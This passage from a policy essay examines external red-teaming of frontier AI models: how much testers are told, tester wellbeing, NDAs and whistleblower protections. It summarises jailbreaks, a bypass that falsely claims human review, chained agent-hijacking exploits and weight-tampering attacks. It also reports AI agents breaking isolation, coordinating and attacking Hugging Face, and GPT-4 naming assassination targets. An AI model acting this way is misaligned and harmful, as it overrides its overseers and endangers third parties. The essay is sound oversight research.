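The harm a leak could do depends on what gets out. Ahmad and colleagues worry that leaking a jailbreak that isn't yet widely known could speed up misuse. A full briefing would also add to the head start that testers already get from early access. According to Charnock and colleagues, complete transcripts of a company's internal tests might contain information about specific pathogens or weak points in the safeguards. Another fear is speeding up rivals, which Labenz thought was why a fellow tester had reported him.

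Casper and colleagues reply that other industries let outsiders see very sensitive things. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also suggest that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a fair point about trade secrets. However, financial auditors in the United States work under common standards and can face legal penalties, while AI testers are mostly bound only by a contract. The comparison with other industries is therefore a better argument for creating similar rules than for sharing everything now.

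Hurel and colleagues describe the current result as a stalemate, in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack information they need. But some secrets matter less to a test than others. A tester can look for jailbreaks without knowing the launch date or how the company made training cheaper, so testers will miss few findings if those facts are withheld. Deciding whether to share details of the safeguards is harder, because those details are among the most useful information for both testers and criminals.

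### Covert tests in computer security

Organisations have long run secret tests of their computer security, but they usually keep the defenders uninformed, not the testers. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008, calls a test "overt" if the organisation's IT staff know about it and agree to it, and "covert" if senior managers have given permission but the IT staff don't know. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can tell the staff whether an alarm comes from the test before they respond as if to a real attack.

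| | Overt test | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| What it is good for | A comprehensive search for weaknesses | Finding out how much damage an attacker could do and how staff respond |
| Coverage | Can be broad | Usually exploits the most basic weaknesses and leaves many others unidentified |
| Cost and risk | Lower | Higher, partly because testers have to work slowly to avoid detection |
| Realism | Staff are on alert | Staff behave as they would on an ordinary day |

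Security teams use overt tests more often than covert ones. This gives little support to keeping AI testers uninformed, because a covert test withholds information from the defenders, not necessarily from the testers. If anything, security practice gives a reason to worry about coverage, because a test that imitates an attacker tends to stop once it has found one way in, while a developer that wants to repair its product needs to find as many as possible.

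An AI company could use the covert method more directly by approving a red-team exercise without telling the staff who monitor for misuse. AISI's work with OpenAI shows why this might be worthwhile. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account. This inference is reasonable, but OpenAI had switched off the bans for AISI. A covert exercise with the bans left on would test whether OpenAI is right.

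NIST gives one reason to limit what testers know. When the same people will test a network from outside and inside, the outside test usually comes first, because an outside attack that used what they had learned inside about the network's layout and settings would be less valid. The testers still get this information for the inside test, so this is only a reason to delay it.

### What uninformed testers miss

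Testers who know little waste time rediscovering what the developer could have told them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company told testers at the two government institutes about its safeguards and their known weaknesses. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The company also gave them detailed content policies, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. Without these policies, a tester could spend days getting a model to produce something the company allows. The institutes' testers could also develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to versions with progressively stronger safeguards.

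Anthropic says this let the testers concentrate on valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". They found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the content could get past the filters completely. They also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

OpenAI describes a case in which testers could have missed a working attack. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two security holes but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the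 user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that understood less about the system might well have decided the holes were harmless and stopped there.

These are the companies' own accounts of programmes they are proud of. AISI agrees that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. But its testers also had months to work, several versions of the models and frequent meetings with engineers, and no uninformed team did the same job for comparison. The cases show that well-informed testers can find serious flaws, but not how many of those flaws the same people would have found without a briefing.

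Without enough information, testers may also be unable to interpret a result, like the biologist who couldn't tell whether a model lacked knowledge or a filter was hiding it. Charnock and colleagues note that some developers report results only with the safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be if somebody finds a jailbreak. An outsider who sees the full internal results can notice this. Charnock and colleagues also expect better context to reduce false alarms.

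Developers can give testers some useful guidance without revealing any secrets. For example, the GPT-4 tester who saw no improvement over GPT-3 apparently needed advice on prompting.

### What have researchers compared?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that background information also points auditors towards likely problems. For example, knowing that a model learned from the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people suggests which biases to look for. Auditors who see the results of internal tests can concentrate on what the company hasn't covered. Their paper makes a good argument for briefing auditors, but it is a review of earlier work and doesn't measure the effect of briefing.

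Experiments have mostly measured the effect of access. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make a small open model forget hazardous biology, which gave them 65 altered models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. (They also tried to break nine models, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests.)

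The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. One of the altered models scored 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised its score to 38%, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 71%. For the best model from each of the eight methods, prompt attacks reached 27% to 39%, and attacks on the model itself reached 36% to 71%. A tester who could only write prompts would usually have concluded that most of the dangerous knowledge was gone.

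This is strong evidence that shallow access produces false negatives, at least for this kind of safeguard on a small model. It is much weaker evidence about briefings, because the researchers varied what an attack could change, not what a person knew. A good briefing also couldn't simply replace deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think that hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when a particular input appears, would remain very hard to find through prompts alone, even for a tester with the entire training dataset.

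In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of testers who didn't know how five models had been trained tried to identify which ones were hiding their abilities. The team got one right, then two after receiving deeper access. With one team and five models, the improvement could easily be luck.

The study closest to the question of briefing is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examines the instructions testers receive. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm and at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried all of them on five models. Another AI system judged the 20,812 usable results.

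More precise instructions didn't reliably make attacks more successful. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they also named a specific harm within it. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. Against one well-defended model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when the instructions named a dangerous substance, because the explicit requests triggered the model's refusals.

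The success rate was higher when instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and lower when they defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% when they didn't). These two comparisons are less reliable because there were only five original sets of instructions, and some other difference between them could explain the results.

The experiment supports the worry that narrow instructions can make testers less effective. Feffer and colleagues conclude that when testers find few harms of some kind, this is evidence about their instructions as well as about the model. But the attackers were AI systems, which may copy examples or avoid forbidden subjects more readily than people do. The instructions also described the task without giving the attackers inside information about the target, such as how its filters worked, so we can conclude little from the results about whether withholding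 such information helps.

No published controlled experiment comparing briefed and uninformed human testers has turned up, though a developer may have run one privately. Researchers could plant known flaws in a model, randomly divide testers into two groups, brief only one group, and count how many flaws each found in the same number of hours. This would be cheap compared with a model launch, and OpenAI or Anthropic could do it during an ordinary red-teaming campaign.

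### What evaluators hide from developers

Outside evaluators also withhold information from developers. AISI wants developers to share their internal results so that it can calibrate its own, and to discuss a model's abilities and safeguards before and during testing, but it doesn't want to reveal its full testing methods. It also suggests "non-logging guarantees", which are promises that the developer won't record what the testers do.

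There is a good reason for this apparent double standard. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without repairing the underlying fault. This could happen by accident if the test prompts ended up in later training data. A test is therefore less useful once the developer has seen it.

Evaluators' secrecy also causes problems. A developer can't fix a flaw it can't reproduce, and it has no reason to trust an alarming result if it doesn't know how the evaluator got it. AISI accepts that it has to share enough for companies to trust its findings and act on them, and in 2024 it was still working out how much to share. Findings about national security are especially hard to share, because the developer may not be cleared to hear the details of the threat.

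A promise not to keep logs also conflicts with security. After AISI's July 2026 incident, it's hard to argue that nobody should watch a cyber test. One compromise would be for an independent body to hold the logs and open them only if something went wrong. Another is for the evaluator to keep a set of test questions private but give the developer full examples of the failures they exposed. The developer could then try to fix the fault, and the evaluator could use the unseen questions to check whether the fix was superficial.

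### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a briefing that names the wrong risk would do more harm than good. Suppose a model has ten areas of risk, one of which contains a hidden flaw that shows up in 1 of every 200 prompts in that area. Each tester can send 1,000 prompts.

An unbriefed tester spreads the attempts evenly, so 100 go to the area with the flaw. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.995^100, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of finding it.

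The developer tells another tester which area it's most worried about. This tester sends 600 prompts there and divides the other 400 among the remaining nine areas. If the developer guessed right, the chance of finding the flaw is 95%. If it guessed wrong, only about 44 prompts go to the area with the flaw, and the chance is 20%.

| Team | Developer named the right area | Developer named the wrong area |
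|---|---|---|
| One unbriefed tester | 39% | 39% |
| One briefed tester | 95% | 20% |
| Two unbriefed testers | 63% | 63% |
| One of each | 97% | 52% |
| Two briefed testers | Nearly 100% | 36% |

With a single tester, the briefing helps if the developer is right more than about 26% of the time. A random guess among ten areas would be right 10% of the time, so the developer has to do somewhat better than chance. It probably guesses that well for a familiar danger, such as help with biological weapons, but it may not for a new kind of product.

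With two testers, the best team is one briefed and one unbriefed if the developer is right between about 26% and 85% of the time. Below that range, two unbriefed testers do better, and above it, two briefed ones do. Most developers presumably fall within the range, so a mixed team is a sensible default. Compared with two briefed testers, it does slightly worse when the developer is right (97% instead of nearly 100%) and much better when the developer is wrong (52% instead of 36%). Anthropic already does something similar, though it doesn't describe it as an experiment in secrecy. Its public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams that know the system well look for subtler flaws.

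In the calculation, a briefing only tells testers where to look. A real briefing may also explain how to prompt the model or get past a filter. Suppose this doubled the briefed tester's success rate, so that the flaw appeared in 1 of every 100 prompts in its area. The briefing would then help even if the developer named the right area only about 5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. In this example, information that makes testers more skilful helps much more than a correct list of the developer's concerns, and it's less likely to narrow the search.

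Unbriefed testers also don't spread their effort evenly; a chemist, for example, will mostly ask about chemistry. If an unbriefed tester covered only five of the ten areas, chosen at random, the chance of finding the flaw would fall from 39% to about 32%. The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the flaw when they see it, that each prompt is independent, and that there's only one flaw to find. It leaves out how serious the flaw is and the harm a leak could do.

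### Briefing in stages

One tester can do both jobs by starting uninformed and getting the briefing later. A tester who spreads 400 prompts over all ten areas and then sends 600 to the area the developer names has a 96% chance of finding the flaw if the developer is right and 18% if the developer is wrong, almost the same as the tester who was briefed from the start. The advantage of a later briefing is that the tester can look for unexpected problems before hearing about the expected ones, which they can't do once they have been briefed.

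Testers could begin with the product as an ordinary user would see it and write down what they find and what they suspect. This would give the developer some idea of what an outsider can discover without help. The developer would then explain its policies, safeguards and known weaknesses, and let testers switch off the filters. It could withhold its own test results until the testers had recorded a preliminary judgement, so that they didn't adjust their conclusions to match the company's. Testers should get basic advice on prompting at the beginning, because the developer would learn little from watching a biologist struggle with the tool.

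Testing in stages takes time, which outside testers often don't have. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and spending one of them uninformed would have been a poor use of the access. When time is that short, it makes more sense to brief the specialists immediately and have other people do the uninformed testing at the same time.

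## How does the work affect the testers?

Nathan Labenz's account of the GPT-4 red team suggests that keeping testers uninformed can be hard on them, but researchers have mostly studied other sources of distress.

### Where the strain comes from

Red teamers may spend hours with violent, sexual or hateful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes two red teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who expected to remember a dead face held up by its hair "for way too long".

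Thinking like an attacker can be upsetting. A content moderator judges what other people have posted, but a red teamer has to come up with, for example, a racist question and coax the model into answering it. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and compare it to acting, since actors sometimes carry a disturbing role into their daily lives. They also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and still showed some when she communicated only by text. Pretending to do harm is therefore probably unpleasant in itself, though the experiment doesn't show that it makes people ill.

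In one test, Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow down AI. Within a few rounds, GPT-4 proposed assassination as the best method, and when he asked for names, it listed specific people and gave reasons for choosing them. He found this chilling, but he had joined the red team knowing roughly what to expect. He was more troubled by OpenAI's refusal to discuss its plans for controlling such models. In an account published by 80,000 Hours, he recalls telling staff that they were putting him in "an uncomfortable position".

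Playing the attacker and handling disturbing material are part of the task. A person or program has to write the hateful prompts and check the answers, whatever the developer explains beforehand. But Labenz's distress came largely from the briefing and the NDA. OpenAI could have given him the same model and prompts while telling him a little about its plans and letting him discuss his worries with someone who knew more.

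A fuller briefing reassures people only if the plans are good, though. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), summarises a Financial Times report that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave because of mental health difficulties. The institute's testers generally know far more about developers' safeguards than Labenz did. Knowing more may have added to their worries, but so may overwork or the institute's accident that July, when AI agents acted against real targets.

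### What researchers have measured

Anthropic published early figures on how the work affects testers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Between November 2021 and June 2022, about 300 crowdworkers tried to make its models say harmful things, and a smaller group reviewed transcripts of the attacks. The reviewers rated how the work made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Their ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for both "ashamed" and "afraid", and 1.73 for "attentive". One reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

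These figures are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic received only 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, and it sent the survey through a Slack channel run by the researchers who assigned their work. Anyone who found the work unbearable could have left before answering. The survey also covered reviewing transcripts, not writing attacks, so it can't show that red teamers felt positive about red teaming, although Pendse and colleagues cite it as evidence that they did.

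*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming for a living, and interviews with 22, all from the summer of 2023. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming, mostly alongside other content work. In the interviews, one worker described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language, and others described intrusive thoughts and guilt outside working hours. The paper also found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Across the whole survey, however, people rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

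In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured people before and after they attacked a model. The 20 participants had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are strongly stereotyped as less able. They spent up to 45 minutes getting chatbots to express that stereotype.

Participants' distress and negative feelings both rose. The average rise in each was about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Participants also felt that others thought less of their group, though their personal self-esteem didn't change measurably. Of the 20 participants, five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame. Yet 14 wanted more time, and participants valued helping to protect others from biased AI.

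The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from that of thinking about a painful stereotype for 45 minutes. The researchers took the second set of measurements right after the task, so we don't know how long the distress lasted, though nobody later reported sustained distress. They also excluded seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly.

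### What carries over from content moderation?

Researchers know more about content moderators than about red teamers, but the evidence on causes is still limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared American moderators with people who did technical support or data labelling, and also studied moderators employed by contractors abroad. It found that moderation may put some workers at higher risk of mental health problems. Nobody had assessed the workers before they started, so the moderators who were struggling may already have been more vulnerable. The paper suggests extending moderators' protections to red teamers.

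Some testers see the same kinds of material as content moderators, but the jobs differ. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week on harmful content, while the median red teamer spent 15. Moderators may also see real people being hurt, whereas red teamers mostly see material generated by a model. But red teamers have to provoke that material themselves, which moderators don't.

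We can learn little from this about how the work affects a virologist who judges laboratory protocols written by an unreleased frontier model. She may never see a disturbing image, and she may work for only a few days. But she could be one of the few people outside the company who know that the model can help make a weapon, and no study seems to have measured how knowing that affects someone. In 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found "little empirical research" on the psychological effects of red teaming of any kind. *Organization Matters* (2025) later reported interviews with red teamers at companies and universities, but the evidence on outside experts who test frontier models is still mostly Labenz's account and news reports like the one about the AI Security Institute.

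### Contract workers and invited experts

Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but more than three-quarters of them were full-time employees. People hired for a single task often have less help. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), crowdworkers often do red teaming and similar work alone, without preparation or support, and the platforms give them few ways to avoid upsetting tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists a lack of mental health protections among the working conditions of American data workers. Pendse and colleagues mention a content moderator who asked permanent staff to help pay for a psychiatrist because her limited health insurance left her unable to afford one.

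An invited scientist is usually better off, with a regular job and perhaps good health insurance. But she may not be sure she's allowed to tell a counsellor at her university about the unreleased model.

### Which protections do developers offer?

Ahmad and colleagues say that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial", but they don't say what OpenAI's own testers receive. Ganguli and colleagues give more detail about Anthropic's crowdworkers, but their account is from 2022 and may not describe what the company does now. The table compares the two papers and OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Red Teaming Network.

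| Protection | Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2021–22 | OpenAI, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and consent | Described the task and the likely material beforehand | Calls informed consent crucial |
| Pay | At least $20 an hour for reviewers; attackers on one platform earned a fee for every five conversations | Pays network members for their time on projects |
| Opt-outs | Attackers chose their own topics; reviewers could preview and skip transcripts | Not mentioned |
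| Rotation | Suggested alternating with less harmful tasks | Not mentioned |
| Counselling | Suggested breaks, walks and mindfulness | Calls mental health resources crucial |
| Contact with other testers | A shared Slack channel for reviewers | Lets network members discuss their findings with one another |
| Someone to answer questions | Researchers answered reviewers' questions on Slack | Not mentioned |
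| Automation | Not mentioned | Recommends it to reduce the time people spend on undesirable content |

It is unknown how well most of these measures work for red teamers. Counselling is a partial solution at best, because only five of the nine red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had used the professional support available to them. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of moderators in which those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not. People in a worse state are more likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't prove that it fails. Some moderators also feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer, so it helps if the counsellor works for someone else.

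An opt-out is of little use to testers who are penalized for taking it. Kim and colleagues promised participants full pay even if they stopped early, and one stopped ten minutes before the end. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students red-teamed image generators and could leave at any point without consequences. A bounty hunter who is paid only for a successful jailbreak can also leave, but gives up the chance to be paid.

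Automation can take over much of the routine work. Even a prepared list of prompts can help. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found it reassuring not to have thought up the questions. But automation may leave people with the tasks that machines can't handle. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this happening in data work, where people increasingly get the complex and sensitive tasks. Rotation would then matter more, because each hour of the remaining work could be worse.

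A named person who answers questions would help someone in Labenz's position most. Pendse and colleagues suggest a similar role, modelled on newsroom ombudspeople who look out for distressed colleagues and direct them to help. In Labenz's case, that person would also have needed permission to discuss OpenAI's plans. Assessors sometimes get this kind of contact, as when METR could question Anthropic's staff about a risk report, but no developer seems to have announced such an arrangement for individual red teamers.

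Developers also have a selfish reason to provide these protections. A red teamer who runs out of ideas will find fewer flaws, and Pendse and colleagues cite research linking uncontrollable stress with lower creativity, though they leave the effect on red teaming as a question for future research. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees worried that becoming hardened to harmful content would cloud their judgement, which could lead a tester to dismiss a seriously harmful answer as ordinary.

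### Can someone consent to test a secret model?

To agree meaningfully, a person needs to know what the work involves, what it might do to them and how they can stop. Most of this isn't confidential. A developer could tell a chemist, before she signs anything:

- She'll spend about 20 hours on a text-only model that doesn't refuse requests.
- She'll have to pose as someone planning an attack.
- The model may be able to do things that no public model can.
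- The company won't discuss its release plans, and she can't discuss the model with colleagues or family.
- She can stop at any time with full pay, and can speak to a particular counsellor who has signed the same NDA.

She learns little about the technology from this, but she does learn that the company has an unreleased model and is worried about chemistry. That would have been a secret in August 2022 but would surprise few people now. If even that is too sensitive, the developer can explain the working conditions first and add the details after she signs the NDA but before she sees the model. She should still be able to turn the job down then. The developer should also ask again whether she wants to do the work when it gives her a much stronger version.

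Warning testers about upsetting content may spoil a test that depends on keeping them uninformed, because it hints at where to look. A broad list of possible topics mostly avoids this, because it doesn't reveal which ones the company suspects are a problem.

A developer hires testers partly because it doesn't know what its model can do, so it can't tell them in advance the worst thing they will find. This makes it harder to obtain their informed consent. The developer can only warn them that they may discover something alarming and have to keep it to themselves.

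A tester who is distressed by violent images or by playing a terrorist can end the exposure by leaving. But leaving doesn't solve the problem for someone frightened by what the model can do, because they still know about it and the NDA usually still applies. So testers should know before they sign whom they'll be able to talk to afterwards.

Pendse and colleagues point out that NDAs may not cover feelings, so red teamers from different companies could meet to talk about the emotional side of the job. That could help a tester who keeps remembering a horrible image. It would have helped Labenz less, because he could hardly have explained his fear without describing GPT-4. He needed to talk to someone who already knew about the model and could tell him something about what came next.

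A developer doesn't have to reveal its control plans to get valid consent, but it should say at the start if it won't discuss them. Labenz learned that the plans were off limits only by asking, after he had put his other work aside. He was so eager to test GPT-4 that he would probably have agreed anyway, and he might have ended up just as worried.

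## What may testers say about what they find?

Nondisclosure agreements usually prevent testers from telling anyone outside the company if they find something alarming in an unreleased model. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with third-party assessors.

### What OpenAI's contracts cover

Under these agreements, nearly everything assessors learn on the job is confidential. This includes information about OpenAI's products, research, finances and customers, as well as the assessors' own results and the terms of the agreement. Information is exempt if it is already public, the assessor had it beforehand, or it came from somebody else who was free to share it.

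Assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The excerpts include no deadline for the company's answer and no limits on its reasons for refusing.

Unreleased models and their outputs are also confidential. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the assessor wants to publish, so a launch can make previously confidential results publishable. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot of a model. OpenAI doesn't normally release early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, so findings from them stay confidential after the launch, even though a helpful-only version shows most clearly what a model can do.

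One excerpt names the parties differently and seems to come from another agreement, and its terms are less restrictive. Researchers can publish non-commercial work on a publicly available version without approval. They must keep information confidential for two years after receiving it, or, for trade secrets, for as long as they remain trade secrets. They may disclose what a law or court order requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

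Suppose a chemist working under this second agreement gets a release candidate to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the same prompt works on the public version after launch, she can publish that result, though she may well decide not to. If it worked only on an early checkpoint, she must get OpenAI's approval or wait two years before publishing. If OpenAI told her why its filter missed the answer, that explanation might be a trade secret, and she may never be able to publish it.

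Read literally, the first agreement would require her to get approval even for the result from the public version. OpenAI may not enforce this strictly. METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard NDA, says it can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

Two years is a long time for a frontier model. Findings about o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, would have become free to discuss around the time it launched GPT-6 Astra. The exception for trade secrets could last much longer. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method easily qualifies. It's less clear that a dangerous answer from a model does, and a tester who wanted to rely on that doubt would need legal advice.

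### What is known about Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published equivalent excerpts, so most of what outsiders know about their terms comes from METR. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information.

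According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could leave the project silently at any point before approving any of that information for publication. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

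METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But all four companies had these terms for one project, so the terms don't show how Anthropic's or Google's ordinary NDAs differ from OpenAI's.

There is a little more evidence about what Anthropic allows. In its published review of the company's sabotage report, METR (2026) discusses the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, which gives readers an outside opinion on whether those passages matter. METR also publicly called Anthropic's claim about its staff survey inaccurate, so Anthropic's terms, whatever they are, allowed serious criticism.

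### Why developers want to see reports first

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Developers also don't want working jailbreaks to be published.

METR thinks it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of trade secrets. METR (2026) describes its own precautions in a post on confidential information. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. These measures make leaks less likely, but the developer is still better able to judge whether a harmless-looking number would help a competitor.

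Developers can also catch mistakes. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and learned on 11 November that a later checkpoint was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. If METR had published on 11 November, some of its figures might have been wrong.

These are good reasons for a developer to see a draft, but they don't justify a veto over the whole report or control over an assessor's conclusions about risk. The developer can correct errors if it has time to comment, and it can protect a trade secret or keep a jailbreak from criminals if it has the right to remove particular details.

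### What happened to METR's reports

Critics of letting developers approve what testers publish fear that a company will delay, soften or block bad news, and that testers who need access to the next model will censor themselves. METR has disclosed an unusual amount about how companies handled its reports, so some of these fears can be checked.

| METR's work | What companies could do | What changed |
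|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication | Details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report came out |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | The same | No changes to conclusions or tone |
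| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Four companies could redact their own information or leave silently | Some supporting detail came out, and METR held back some unflattering claims |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work | Redactions, corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

Sato listed the GPT-5 redactions, which didn't change METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and wouldn't judge the conclusions, and METR reports that OpenAI kept to it. But the understanding wasn't binding, and OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust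 formal oversight".

The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test, because the news was so bad for OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. In August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not stop them from reporting that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

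The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, which makes it harder for readers to check their interpretation.

OpenAI also influenced the report before anyone wrote a draft. It set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. A developer that can define the scope has less need to censor the findings. Still, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they said their data was incomplete.

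The evidence for self-censorship comes from METR itself. METR knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and says this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful writer would drop some claims like that, but METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is a bigger loss, because customers and governments want to know which company is the most careless.

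METR stands by its conclusions in both reports. As a partial remedy for hidden redactions, each report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. If a company insisted on hiding something important, METR could change the statement, much as a financial auditor can give a qualified opinion. The remedy depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and METR didn't mention every cut to the Frontier Risk Report.

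No published case shows OpenAI blocking one of METR's conclusions. This is only mildly reassuring, because an assessor who had signed the published terms couldn't freely describe a blocked report. Similarly, because companies could leave the risk assessment silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

METR also has more bargaining power than most testers. It is well known, and it took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A chemist hired for 20 hours probably couldn't negotiate the wording of a redaction statement.

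### Where can a worried tester go?

Testers can safely take their findings first to the team that runs the programme, since it already knows about the model. If the team won't listen, they might try the company's board. Nathan Labenz did both in 2022, but he also consulted friends outside OpenAI, and the company removed him from the programme. An NDA could prevent some of this trouble by naming a board member or an independent person whom testers may contact.

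Outside testers who go to a regulator lack the protection that California's Senate Bill 53 gives some of a developer's own employees. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes independent contractors and METR's staff.

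California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by protecting contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess the risk of critical harm. This would have covered many external testers.

California's Senate Bill 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This doesn't help much with findings from a pre-release test, because most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. A model deceiving its developer doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. The law also gives outside testers no specific protection against a claim that their report breached the NDA.

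A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects contractors from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. It doesn't explicitly protect them from claims for breach of contract.

The European Union offers broader protection. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive covers people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work, including self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff and volunteers. They can't sign away these rights in a contract. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has accepted reports through a secure channel since November 2025.

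The directive also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. It's uncertain how much the directive would help an American who tested a model in California under an American contract.

Most of these laws also apply only to reports of a suspected breach of the law. A developer can be careless, or have no convincing plan for controlling its next model, without breaking any law. Labenz's concerns about GPT-4's successors would probably have fallen outside all of these protections. A tester with such concerns can still go to the press, but usually risks a lawsuit and the loss of access to future models.

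### Safe harbours

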